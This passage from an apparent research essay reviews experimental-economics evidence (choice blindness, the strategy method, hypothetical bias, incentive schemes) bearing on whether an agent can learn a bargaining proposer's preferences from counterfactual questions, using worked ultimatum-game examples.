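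If A could report that she goes half by her own wishes and half by what people expect, the agent would not need a hypothetical. With a *w* of 0.5, her demand of 575 at an *N* of 650 gives a *V* of 500. Her report may be less accurate than people's reports about choosing homes, though. Morris and colleagues' participants saw every feature labeled on a screen in each of 100 choices, while a proposer makes only ten or twenty demands and has only her own idea of the norm. She may also prefer to think of herself as someone who makes up her own mind. The agent could still ask the direct question at the end as a check. If the answer differed greatly from the counterfactual one, that would be a reason to trust neither.

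Evidence on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose, is less encouraging. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen. Participants detected at most about a quarter of these switches. Asked to explain their choice, many gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

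This contradicts Morris and colleagues less than it might seem to. Their participants reported tendencies over a long series of choices with clearly labeled features, while Johansson and colleagues' participants explained single choices between faces without having been told what to look at. A proposer's single demand in round 3 is more like the choice of a face, so a fluent account of why she made it deserves little trust. The face experiment also suggests that the agent should show the proposer the record of her demand and make sure that the record is right. If the agent tells her that she demanded 620 in round 3 when she demanded 660, she may not notice, and may answer as someone who had demanded 620.

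### Whether the question changes the answer

A proposer may also have had no view about what she would have demanded until the agent asked. Stuart Armstrong calls a short question about something a person has not yet considered a one-step hypothetical. Such a question might reveal a preference she already had, or it might lead her to form one that she later keeps. He expects some of both, along with contradictions between answers to differently worded questions. He therefore wants each question to be brief and to come before any others in a given period, so that the answer is close to her first reaction.

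Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. If one could ask at many times and in many wordings, without any question affecting the next, the prices would vary a good deal around an average of about 5.5. They would also depend on the time of day and on whether the question included the word "handmade", even though the word was accurate. One would then have to decide which prices reflected the person's real preference. In practice, he thinks, one could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and later answers became "tainted".

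A reader with the username tailcalled replied in the comments that the first answers might be the tainted ones. People usually think their opinions improve the longer they consider a subject, so a price named on the spot may be less reliable than one named after several questions.

Which of them is right depends on what the agent will use the answer for. To explain the demands that A made in rounds 1 to 10, it needs the preferences she had then, and reflection can only take her further from them. To bargain for her in future, her considered view might be more useful, even if she formed it while answering. But the equations combine an actual demand with an answer and assume the same *V* and *w* behind both. If her *V* rises from 500 to 540 while she thinks about the question, she answers 685 instead of 665. The agent then calculates a *w* of 0.39 and a *V* of 457, which is lower than both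 her old and new values and lower than the model allows.

Armstrong's limit of one or two questions would not rule out the method, since the simulated agent needed fewer than two on average. Still, Armstrong would have the least trust in the later answers of the proposers who need the most questions. He also suggests a partial remedy. If a person has the same habit with many objects, such as naming higher prices at a certain time of day, one can learn the habit from other objects and correct a single answer for it.

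Bargainers think about what might have been even when nobody asks them to. Galinsky and colleagues (2002), in *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted*, found that negotiators whose first offer was accepted immediately were more likely to think about how they could have done better. They were also less satisfied than negotiators who had to bargain for longer, even when their deal was better. So when the agent asks A to imagine that the responder accepted her 660, she may think that she should have asked for more. Her answer would then reflect some of this regret as well as her new idea of the norm. Asking her to imagine that an accepted demand was rejected might instead make her relieved that she did not ask for more. A real proposer who has just regretted a low demand may also raise her next one.

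### Teaching people how to answer

If wording and mood affect people's answers, one could try to use them to steer people toward answers that fit the agent's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns a goal from people's comparisons between examples of behavior. The program needs a model of how people make these comparisons. One model assumes that they prefer the example with the better outcome, and another that they prefer the one with the better decisions. For instance, a lottery winner has a better outcome than a loser, but both made the same poor decision to buy a ticket.

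Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. Three groups of nine people differed only in the question they were asked: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly toward the outcome model, while the question about decision-making had no significant effect on fit.

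In a second version of the game, vehicles could enter tunnels that took them to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that they would consider how good the vehicle's prospects were by the end of each route. The only significant shift was toward judging the quality of the decisions. With groups this small, any one of these results could be due to chance, but they suggest that you can't reliably tell how people will interpret a question just by reading it.

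Training had larger effects. After Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten people to calculate and use one of the two measures, the participants' answers fitted the corresponding model much better. In a new game with different scoring rules, the training still worked for the outcome measure but not for the decision measure, which is harder to calculate. People trained to judge decisions said they found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect they were tired. A better fit did not always lead to better learning. A program that used the outcome model and learned from people trained to judge outcomes did worse than one that learned from untrained people. The researchers think this happened because the outcome model sometimes cannot identify the goal.

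One could train proposers in the same way, by teaching them the agent's rule for *N*. Suppose that an acceptance of 660 would actually raise A's idea of the norm only to 740. Without training, she answers 620, and the agent infers the wrong *w* and *V* for her. With training, she answers 665, and it infers both correctly. But when the agent later bargains for her and a responder accepts 660, it will demand 665, although she would have demanded 620.

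## Choices stated in advance compared with choices made in play

An investigator who asks before the reply arrives can get a binding answer about what the proposer would demand after either reply. Experimental economists have used this method since the 1960s, mostly with responders, and have often checked whether people's advance answers match their choices in play.

### How the strategy method works

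Suppose a proposer is dividing 1,000 with a responder and can offer 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500. Under direct response, the ordinary procedure, the responder learns the offer and then accepts or rejects it. Under the strategy method, he writes down whether he would accept each possible offer before he learns the actual one. Say he rejects 0, 100 and 200 and accepts the rest. The proposer, who hasn't seen these answers, offers 400. Since the responder accepted 400 in advance, the experimenter pays him 400 and the proposer 600. Direct response would have shown only that he accepts 400. His written answers also show that he would have accepted 300 and rejected 200.

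The responder has a reason to fill in the form honestly. His answer for 200 matters only if the proposer offers 200. If he would rather both players got nothing than accept that offer, but writes "accept", he risks an outcome he likes less and gains nothing if the offer is different. An honest answer is therefore better for him as long as he thinks an offer of 200 is possible. If he is certain that nobody will offer it, he has no financial reason to think about that line.

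Some experimenters ask only for the smallest offer a responder would accept. This is quicker, but it assumes he would accept any larger offer, and many responders in the Dutch survey described earlier turned down very generous offers.

Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method in 1967. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) recounts that he wanted to improve on a procedure in which people wrote down their reasons for every choice. In his version, people first played the game in the ordinary way until they understood it. They then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most experimenters now skip the practice, discussion and revision, and just collect the strategies.

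The strategy method is most useful for situations that seldom arise. In a game run by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, the first player could take 550 for each player or let the second player choose between two other divisions. Only 5 of 66 first players let the second player choose. The researchers still learned what all 66 second players wanted, whereas direct response would have told them about only 5.

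### Brandts and Charness's survey

According to standard game theory, people should make the same choices whether they state them in advance (the strategy method) or make them during play (direct response). Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods and classified 16 as showing no difference, 9 as mixed and 4 as showing a clear difference. Small samples may have hidden some real differences. In one trust game that they classified as mixed, 8 of 19 responders cooperated under direct response and 5 of 19 under the strategy method. With so few people, a gap of 16 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

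The most consistent pattern is that people punish more under direct response. Punishing here means giving up money to make another player lose some, as when someone rejects a low offer. All five studies that measured punishment found this pattern, and the table gives figures from four of them.

| What people could punish | Punished under direct response | Punished under the strategy method |
|---|---|---|
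| An unequal offer in small ultimatum games | 44% | 30% |
| An offer of 3 out of 10 in an ultimatum game | almost 90% | about 50% |
| An offer of 2 out of 10 in the same game | 100% | 61% |
| An unfavorable choice after an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| An unfavorable choice after a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
| A selfish choice, when punishing was cheap | 42% | 0% |

In the last of these games, by Jeannette Brosig and colleagues, a responder could give up 2 German marks to take 14 from the other player. When punishing cost 7 marks instead, the two methods no longer differed much, perhaps because few people were willing to pay that much. In the fifth study, cooperators imposed nearly twice as large a penalty on defectors under direct response.

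Some of these figures are weak evidence. The differences in the small ultimatum games were not statistically significant. Proposers rarely offer 2 out of 10, so the 100 percent figure probably comes from a handful of responders. If the method made no difference, the chance that all five studies would show more punishment under direct response would be 1 in 32, and the chance that all five would differ in the same direction, whichever it was, would be 1 in 16.

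All four clear differences between the methods came from experiments in which people stated at most two choices, even though other experiments asked for three or more. Brandts and Charness had expected people to find each situation easier to imagine when there were only a few. The result is not encouraging for a counterfactual preference query, which asks for only one choice. Three of the four differences also came from games that people played just once, which suggests that the methods may give more similar results once people know the game. A proposer who answers a query after ten rounds has that experience.

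Most of these comparisons are between group averages, whereas the agent must learn about one person. In a market-entry game, the average number of people entering the market was about the same under both methods, but individuals' patterns of choices differed between the two. Other studies found people more consistent. Joep Sonnemans had people search for a good price, both by hand and by writing down a strategy, and the two led to the same decision 92 percent of the time. In a trust game by Yuk-fai Fong and colleagues, 12 of 80 responders paid a small fee to change their stated choice once it was time to act, half of them to give more and half to give less.

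### Trust and public goods

In a trust game, the first player can send money to a second, the experimenter increases it, and the second player decides how much to return. In the version Casari and Cason (2009) used in *The strategy method lowers measured trustworthy behavior*, each player started with 10, and the first could send all of it or nothing. If the first player sent the 10, the second received 50 and could return anything from 0 to 60. Under the strategy method, second players chose how much to return before they knew whether they would receive the money.

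First players sent the money about equally often under both methods. According to Brandts and Charness, second players returned 12.6 on average under direct response but only 7.4 under the strategy method, so sending the 10 made money on average under direct response and lost money under the strategy method. More than three times as many second players returned half of the available surplus under direct response as under the strategy method. Actual play can therefore make people more generous as well as more punitive, perhaps because a second player who has just received 50 from a stranger feels an obligation that someone filling in a form does not.

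Sara Solnick's trust game showed little difference between choices stated in advance and choices made in play. Second players returned about 31 percent under the strategy method, in which they stated a return for each of 11 possible amounts, and about 30 percent when they decided after seeing the actual amount in a written message. When players exchanged real dollar bills, second players returned less than half as much, so handling cash affected returns far more than the timing of the decision did.

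Evidence from public goods games is more favorable to advance answers. In these games, group members decide how much of their money to put into a shared fund that benefits everyone. Fischbacher and colleagues (2001) had people fill in a table with how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. Some people, known as conditional cooperators, give more when others give more, while free riders give nothing whatever the others do.

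In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) had the same people make choices under both methods, to compare each person's table with their behavior in play. People whose tables showed conditional cooperation also cooperated conditionally in play, and the free riders contributed less than everyone else. Most of the inconsistencies between tables and play occurred in the first part of the repeated game. In an earlier experiment by Fischbacher and Gächter, which Brandts and Charness describe, most people's actual contributions were within two tokens of their tables in at least 7 of 10 rounds.

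This is roughly what the agent needs, since a conditional cooperator's table shows how they respond to what others do. But a consistent table may not reflect a person's values. In two small studies, people grouped with computers, which cannot benefit from cooperation, filled in tables that were just as cooperative. Some of them had probably misunderstood the game, and a person can act on the same misunderstanding under both methods.

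### Ultimatum bargaining

The evidence on ultimatum games is contradictory. *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* (Chen and Schonger, 2023) reports that responders accept more offers under direct response, while the studies in Brandts and Charness's table show them rejecting more. In Chen and Schonger's online experiment, 78 pairs divided 50 cents, and the proposers did not know which method the responders would use. Responders accepted 92 percent of offers under direct response and about 72 percent under the strategy method. After adjusting for the size of the offers, the gap was 22 percentage points. The estimates in their table imply that a proposer would have had to offer about 14 cents more to offset this gap, though their text gives 17.

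They also ran a laboratory experiment in Magdeburg with 418 people and a sum of one euro. Half the groups read neutral instructions. The other half read instructions that called the proposer a "dictator" and the responder a "subject", to make the relationship feel more charged. Adjusted for offer size, acceptance was 18 points higher under direct response with the neutral words and 27 points higher with the charged ones.

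This adjustment is questionable. The direct-response data cover only the offers that proposers made, whereas the strategy-method data cover every possible offer. To compare them, Chen and Schonger assume that acceptance rises in a straight line with the offer, but their line puts acceptance of the highest offers above 100 percent. If acceptance instead climbs steeply and then levels off, the line will be too low for the nearly even offers that proposers usually make. Direct response could then seem to increase acceptance even if it had no effect. Chen and Schonger also say that comparing one outcome per pair would suggest more acceptance under the strategy method, which they attribute to slightly lower offers under direct response. The online experiment does not have this problem, although it was small.

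Chen and Schonger also reviewed 63 ultimatum experiments from 31 earlier papers, described in their web appendix. Acceptance was 20 points higher under direct response, but the method may not account for the whole gap because different researchers ran the experiments with different people and rules. The studies in Brandts and Charness's table compared the two methods more directly.

*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 8,000 people on Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They played a small ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. The choice of method made little difference to how often second players rejected unfair offers or rewarded cooperation. Under the strategy method, they were less likely to reject fair offers or reward defection, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes.

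For short, neutrally worded games, this result deserves more weight than those of the smaller experiments. But people playing for small sums online may be calmer than people in a laboratory, so the result does not establish what happens when emotions are strong. If the researchers are right about the mistakes, an advance answer may sometimes be a better guide to what a person wants than their choice in play.

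### Why the methods might differ

The usual explanation for greater punishment under direct response is emotion. In one theory of anger, a responder's frustration is the amount by which an offer falls short of what he expected. If he expects 450 and the proposer offers 200, accepting would leave him 250 short. When he fills in a sheet, no one has disappointed him yet, so he can consider an offer of 200 calmly. Similarly, gratitude could explain the larger returns in Casari and Cason's trust game.

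But Brandts and Charness did not find that the methods differed significantly more in games that involve emotions. Anger cannot explain why Chen and Schonger's responders accepted more offers when they faced them directly. In an ultimatum experiment by Olivier Armantier, responders named the smallest offer they would accept and could try to change their answer after seeing the actual offer. They tried only 6 percent of the time, most often when the offer was just below their minimum. In those cases, they could change the outcome only by accepting an offer they had said they would reject.

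Another explanation is that people think differently when they consider every case at once. Sally Blount and Max Bazerman asked some responders in a $10 ultimatum game for the smallest amount they would accept, and the median answer was $5. They gave others a series of choices about the same offers, one by one, and the median minimum was $2.50.

A responder may also fail to keep the cases separate. In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, a plan for an experiment like the large one on MTurk, Chen and Roel (2019) suggest that someone who expects a selfish offer may respond harshly even to the generous offers on the sheet, whereas a responder who actually receives a generous offer knows that his expectation was wrong. Similarly, the rejection a proposer remembers may influence her answer to a counterfactual preference query about a different reply.

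### A principle that costs little to state

Chen and Schonger argue that the strategy method can change the game itself, even for a calm and careful responder. Suppose he is offered 200, and standing up for himself by rejecting the offer is worth 50 to him. Under direct response, he accepts because 200 is more than the 50 he would get from rejecting.

Now suppose he fills in a sheet and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the offer will be 200. Writing "accept" next to 200 is worth 20 to him on average. If he feels the satisfaction of standing up for himself as soon as he writes "reject", that answer is worth the full 50, so he writes "reject". His answer is sincere, since he will go without the money if the offer is 200. He prefers rejection on the sheet because he will probably never have to give up the 200.

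The result would be different if he felt the satisfaction only when he actually turned money down. Rejecting would then be worth 10 percent of 50, or 5, and he would write "accept", just as he would in play. Chen and Schonger's theory paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, shows more generally that the two methods are strategically equivalent if the payoffs under the strategy method are an affine transformation of those in play, meaning the payoffs in play multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Multiplying both 200 and 50 by 0.1 preserves their order, but multiplying only the 200 reduces it to 20, which is less than 50.

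The condition must hold for everything players care about, but the experimenter controls only the money. In this example, the methods give different answers whenever he thinks the chance of an offer of 200 is below 25 percent. Chen and Roel also suggest that selfish people might use their answers to unlikely moves to show that they are nice to nice people and nasty to nasty ones.

An experiment by Theo Offerman and colleagues fits this explanation. People played a cooperation game and also wrote down a strategy for it. Without advice, 3 of 31 choices contradicted the written strategy. When the researchers recommended a strict strategy of punishing any defection, 8 of 30 choices contradicted it. Typically, the person had written down the strict strategy but relented when it required punishment.

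The agent will never carry out the answer to a counterfactual preference query, so a proposer who likes to think of herself as tough or fair can answer that way without affecting the outcome. Her answer could reflect how she would like to behave, even if she tries to answer honestly.

### Siniscalchi's bets on moves that never happen

The strategy method gives people little reason to think about events they consider almost impossible, and none to think about events they consider impossible. In *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, Siniscalchi (2022) asks when an experimenter can still find out what people believe about such events.

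In his main example, Ann can end the game at once, in which case she and Bob get 2 each, or continue. If she continues, they each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. If both choose B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If both choose S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If their choices differ, they get nothing. If Ann expects Bob to choose S, she can get at most 1 by continuing, so she takes the 2.

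An experimenter who wants to check whether Ann expects S could offer her a bet on Bob's choice. But if Ann ends the game, Bob never chooses, so nobody can settle the bet. It is also hard to find out what Bob thinks Ann would do if she continued. If he is initially certain that she will end the game, he gives continuing a probability of zero, so calculating a probability conditional on her continuing would require dividing by zero.

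Siniscalchi's solution uses a modified strategy method:

1. Ann and Bob each report a complete plan, including what they would do if Ann continued, and bet on the other's plan.
2. The experimenter picks one of them at random to play the game and makes the other's moves according to the reported plan.
3. The person who plays has an equal chance of receiving the winnings from the game, the winnings from the bet, or a small bonus for having followed the reported plan.

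The experimenter can see from Bob's plan whether he would have chosen S, so Ann can now win or lose her bet even if she ends the game. Selten's method binds people to their plans, whereas here they may depart from their plans but lose the bonus if their play contradicts what they reported.

The solution requires what Siniscalchi calls structural rationality. Players must treat every point where they might have to move as possible, however unlikely, and choose a plan that is best given some such beliefs. If Bob thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that Ann will continue, he has a reason to bet honestly on what she would do next. The more usual assumption of sequential rationality, under which players choose well at each point given their beliefs there, is not enough. If Bob is certain that Ann will end the game, he expects the experimenter to call off his bet, so he is indifferent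 between betting honestly and dishonestly.

This is a mathematical result, and it doesn't show that people think this way. Chen and Schonger's argument shows how easily another motive could outweigh a tiny chance of winning. If the responder in the earlier example thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of an offer of 200, accepting it would be worth 0.0002 to him on average, compared with the 50 he got from writing "reject".

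The result also depends on asking before the game, when a proposer can still think of the responder accepting her 600 as unlikely but possible. By the time an agent asks her a counterfactual preference query, she knows the responder rejected it, so the agent cannot use Siniscalchi's bets to give her a reason to answer carefully.

### Using the method with proposers

Almost all of this evidence concerns responders or other second movers, whose task is usually simpler than the proposer's. A responder judges an offer, while a proposer has to infer something about other people from a reply and then choose a new demand to make of someone else.

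The closest comparison I would draw from Brandts and Charness's survey is not an ultimatum game at all.

In a dictator experiment by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, people divided $40, learned how one other person had divided it, and then divided $40 again. With the strategy method, they instead stated their second division in advance for each of 21 possible choices by the other person. Cason and Mui found no significant differences between the methods. Like a proposer, these people divided money after learning something about how others behave, but fear of rejection plays no part in a dictator game.

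An experimenter could also use the strategy method with ultimatum proposers. Suppose person A, with a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5, has just demanded 600 in round 1. Before she learns the reply, the experimenter asks her for two round 2 demands, one in case the responder accepts and one in case the responder rejects. She writes 650 and 525. The experimenter then carries out the demand that matches the actual reply, so A has a reason to take both seriously. The norm signals are 800 and 550, so the agent can work out her *w* and *V* from the two demands, just as it could from an accurate answer to a query.

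A would also state both demands in the same frame of mind if she stated them in advance, whereas a query combines a choice made in play with an answer given later. Suppose a real rejection makes A stubborn, and she demands 555 instead of 525. Asked afterwards what she would have demanded after an acceptance, she calmly answers 650. The agent calculates a *w* of 0.62 and a *V* of about 558, when the true values are 0.5 and 500. Demands stated in advance avoid this error, but they may not predict what A will do when she is angry. Seeing the two cases side by side could also lead her to make her demands differ more than they would in play, because she may assume that two questions should have different answers.

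Stating a complete strategy would be impractical for a long game. Over ten rounds, a proposer would have to state 1,023 demands to cover every possible sequence of replies. If the agent asks only one round ahead, she has to state 19. This provides the same information as the clearest wording of the query, in which she imagines being back at the moment just after a reply, but the agent has to be present before each reply arrives.

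## Answers with nothing at stake, and answers given for advantage

A proposer neither gains nor loses money by her answer to a counterfactual preference query. Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has consequences. The bias can affect people who are trying to be honest. A proposer may also mislead the agent on purpose, because someone could use her answer against her or because she wants to make a good impression.

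### Bargaining for money and for nothing

Researchers can measure hypothetical bias in bargaining by having some people play for money and others play the same game without pay. Forsythe and colleagues did this with the ultimatum and dictator games. When they repeated the games, the results were similar for paid players but not for unpaid ultimatum players.

In *Economic Games on the Internet* (Amir, Rand and Gal, 2012), 756 people on MTurk played one of four games, either for up to $1 or with no money at stake. In the dictator game, unpaid players gave away more than paid ones. In the ultimatum game, unpaid proposers offered slightly less than paid ones, a difference of borderline significance. Pay made no significant difference in the trust game or the public goods game.

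It makes sense that pay has opposite effects in the two games. A paid dictator gives up real money by being generous. A paid ultimatum proposer gains more from a high demand but also loses more if the responder rejects it, while an unpaid proposer can demand a lot without risking any money.

Gillis and Hettler (2007), in *Hypothetical and Real Incentives in the Ultimatum Game*, had students divide $10 in each of ten rounds, which is closer to the situation where an agent would use the query. Twelve proposers received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, and 30 others played unpaid in three separate sessions. First-round offers did not differ significantly, but over all ten rounds the unpaid proposers offered less. In each unpaid session, the ten-round average was 8 to 12 percent below the first-round average, while in the paid session the two were almost the same. So pay may affect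 how proposers change their demands as replies come in, which is what the query is about. But there was only one paid session, and one of the unpaid groups offered slightly more than the paid group, so the gap could reflect differences between the groups.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, found no difference in average giving between paid and unpaid dictators among 1,195 people dividing £1. But unpaid dictators chose equal or nearly equal splits more often, and fewer of them gave everything away. When 308 people divided £5, average giving differed clearly between the two groups. The table gives average offers as a percentage of the sum.

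| Game | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator, $1 (Amir and colleagues) | 43.8 | 33.2 |
| Dictator, £1 (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | about 42 | about 42 |
| Dictator, £5 (Brañas-Garza and colleagues) | 41.1 | 31.4 |
| Ultimatum, $1 (Amir and colleagues) | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Ultimatum, $10, first round (Gillis and Hettler) | 36.8 | 39.8 |
| Ultimatum, $10, all ten rounds (Gillis and Hettler) | 32.9 | 40.0 |

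The last unpaid figure is the average of the three sessions, weighted by session size. Gillis and Hettler's summary table gives 34.1, which does not fit their session averages.

Some "unpaid" players may have expected money. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 more people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money from the £5 game. Nobody was going to, but people who read that the payments were hypothetical put the chance at 30 percent on average, and people who were told to imagine the situation put it at 40 percent. The average fell to 10 percent only when people were told bluntly that the money was not real. Those people gave away 41 percent of the sum, compared with 33 percent for people who read "hypothetical".

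That 33 percent does not fit well with the result in the table, where dictators who had also read that payments were hypothetical gave 41 percent. Being asked about the chance of payment just before deciding may have changed how people played. If so, small details of the procedure can matter about as much as the money. An agent that wants an unpaid answer should at least say plainly that no money depends on it.

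Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, reviewed research on larger and smaller sums and found no consistent effect there either. They suggest mixing paid and unpaid studies may be one reason.

### Bias in a change of demand

The agent needs to know how much a proposer's demand changes with a reply, so it matters whether the bias is the same after every reply. Person A (*V* = 500, *w* = 0.5) demands 650 for real money after an acceptance of 600 (*N* = 800), and she should answer 525 when the agent asks about a rejection (*N* = 550). Suppose she overstates all her unpaid demands by 36, the gap between unpaid and paid ultimatum proposers in the study by Amir and colleagues. She then answers 561, and the agent calculates *w* = 0.64 and *V* = 567.

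The error arises because the agent subtracts an unpaid demand from a paid one. It could instead ask a second question, about what she would have demanded if her 650 had been accepted, which would put *N* at 825. She would answer 699 instead of 663. Her two unpaid answers would then differ by 138, half the difference of 275 in *N*, which gives the agent the correct *w* of 0.5. It can then find the correct *V* from her paid demand of 650.

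This works only if the bias is constant. If A overstates her demand by 36 when she imagines an acceptance but answers accurately when she imagines a rejection, the same calculation gives a *w* of 0.37. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) argues that economists have mostly compared average choices with and without pay, which doesn't show whether pay alters the effect of something else, such as a reply. To learn that, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment.

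Fitzgerald reanalyzed three experiments that varied both the stakes and another condition. In one, dictators divided five euros that started out either in their own envelope or in the other person's. Playing for no money raised the average transfer by more than nine percentage points. It changed the effect of the starting envelope in the opposite direction by a larger amount, though that estimate was very imprecise. In an experiment on yogurt, people were 18 percentage points more likely to say they would buy when no money was involved. The effect of showing them a virtual supermarket changed by less than a third as much, and that change could have been due to chance.

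An experimenter could test the query in the same way, by having paid and unpaid proposers respond to both acceptances and rejections. The figures in the table above cannot replace this test, because paid and unpaid proposers might react differently to a rejection even if they made the same demands on average.

### Prices and moral choices

Most research on hypothetical bias is about what people say they would pay for things. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) combined 131 such studies. Fitzgerald cites earlier reviews in which people overstated what they would pay for public goods, such as environmental protection, by between 35 and 200 percent. The gap tends to be smaller for ordinary products. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt) found an average gap of 21 percent across 77 studies. It also found that indirect methods, which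 infer a price from people's choices between products, overstated what people would pay more than direct questions did. The query is also indirect, so being indirect does not protect it from this bias.

Studies of moral choices have also found gaps between what people say they would do and what they do. In 2012, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money or give it up to spare another person electric shocks. These people kept more money, and allowed more shocks, than people who only imagined the choice said they would. Adding detail to the imagined situation brought answers closer to actual behavior, which is a reason to show a proposer the full record of the game.

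In a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues, people could press a button to give one mouse a painful shock and spare five others. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. Of those who faced the cages, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of those who only read about the situation said they would. People's answers to the usual written dilemmas also failed to predict what they did with the mice. In the first experiment people behaved more selfishly than the answers suggested, while in the mouse experiment they were more willing to cause harm for a better result. The agent cannot use either gap as a general correction to a bargainer's answers.

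### Reminders, consequences and random payment

Penn and Hu found that three remedies significantly reduced hypothetical bias: telling people about the bias before they answer (known as cheap talk), persuading them that their answers will have consequences, and asking how certain they are, then discounting the uncertain answers. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, stressing the value of honest answers reduced the bias by 95 percent. That figure comes from pooled studies of spending, and the reduction would probably be smaller in bargaining.

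Cheap talk would be hard to use with proposers. A survey about prices can warn people that they are likely to overstate what they would pay, but an agent doesn't know whether a particular proposer will overstate or understate her demand, so it can't tell her which mistake to avoid. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, also found that these warnings work better when the bias is large and when the good is public.

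Giving the answer consequences suits the query better, because the agent may be about to bargain for her. It could say, "I will use your answer to decide what to demand for you tomorrow." This gives her a reason to think carefully, but she may then describe how she wants the agent to bargain instead of how she has bargained herself.

Experimenters can also pay for one choice drawn at random, as in the ranking procedure that Savage learned from Wallis. Gillis and Hettler report that Friedel Bolle got good results this way in the ultimatum game, but that Martin Sefton found dictators more generous when he paid them for randomly selected rounds. In the £5 experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, dictators who knew that only one person in ten would be paid gave away 42.4 percent, about the same as unpaid dictators, while fully paid dictators gave 31.4 percent. A one-in-ten chance of £5 is worth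 only 50 pence on average, which may have been too little to matter. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments with students that found similar behavior under full and random payment.

Fitzgerald favors random payment as a compromise that poorer researchers can afford. For the query, both the prize and the chance of winning it would need to be large enough for a proposer to care.

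### Paying for an answer about the past

Random payment works because the experimenter can carry out whichever choice the draw selects. Once a responder has rejected 600, no draw can select the case in which he accepted it. The experimenter also can't pay the proposer for accuracy, because there is no record of what she would have done. Paying her when her answer fits the agent's model would only reward her for guessing the model's prediction. If the experimenter paid her when a later demand matched her answer, she could earn the money by changing the demand to fit.

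An experimenter could replay the game with the other reply and carry out her stated demand against a responder whose decisions are already on record, but she still knows about the real rejection. Suppose she wants only money and is certain that any responder would accept a demand of 500. She thinks there are two equally likely kinds of population: a lenient one, in which 95 percent of responders accept 600, and a strict one, in which 75 percent do. Demanding 600 earns her 510 on average, so she tries it. The table shows what she should do next.

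| What she has seen | Chance that the next responder accepts 600 | Average earnings from demanding 600 | Best demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rejection | 78% | 470 | 500 |
| One acceptance | 86% | 517 | 600 |
| One rejection and one acceptance | 79% | 474 | 500 |

In the real game she saw a rejection and demanded 500. The true answer to the query is 600. But if the replay uses another responder from the same population, who accepts her 600, she has seen both replies, and 500 is again her best demand. The payment gives her a reason to use everything she knows, even though answering the query correctly means ignoring the rejection. If she answers 500, the agent will wrongly conclude that the reply made no difference to her.

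A replay with people from a different population avoids this:

1. The experimenter recruits many separate groups of responders, for example at different universities. Each responder states in advance which demands he would accept, knowing that the experimenter may carry out his answers. The experimenter also picks one person at random in each group to be its first responder.
2. The proposer plays her own game with one group. The responder rejects 600, and she demands 500.
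3. The experimenter finds another group whose first responder accepts 600, shows her that reply and explains how he chose the group.
4. She states a demand for a second responder, drawn at random from the new group.
5. The experimenter looks up that responder's recorded answer and pays both of them accordingly.

If she thinks she can learn nothing about the new group from her own, her only evidence about it is a single acceptance, and 600 is her best demand. The experimenter must choose a group whose first responder accepts 600, rather than search one group for somebody who does. Almost every group contains such a person, so she would learn nothing about the others from his acceptance.

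She now has a reason to be truthful, but only a weak one to avoid small lies. If she claims that she would have demanded 700, which she expects everyone to reject, she gives up 517 on average. If she says 500 to seem fair, she gives up only 17.

The replay shows how she treats a new group after an acceptance, which is useful only if she would have treated the old group the same way. A real acceptance would also have earned her 600, so the experimenter would have to pay her 600 to recreate that. The design is practical mainly for histories of one or two rounds, because ten replies can come in 1,024 different sequences and the experimenter might need a very large number of groups to find one that matches.

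It is easier to pay a proposer for her view of the norm, because the experimenter can check it against other people's ratings. In a procedure devised by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber, people rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches the most common one. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses this procedure to study what people consider appropriate when a language model plays the dictator or ultimatum game on someone's behalf. An agent could describe a game in which a responder accepted 600, ask a proposer how others would rate various next demands, and pay her for being right. This would help the agent check its rule for *N*, but it would not measure how much weight she gives the norm.

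### When the other party asks

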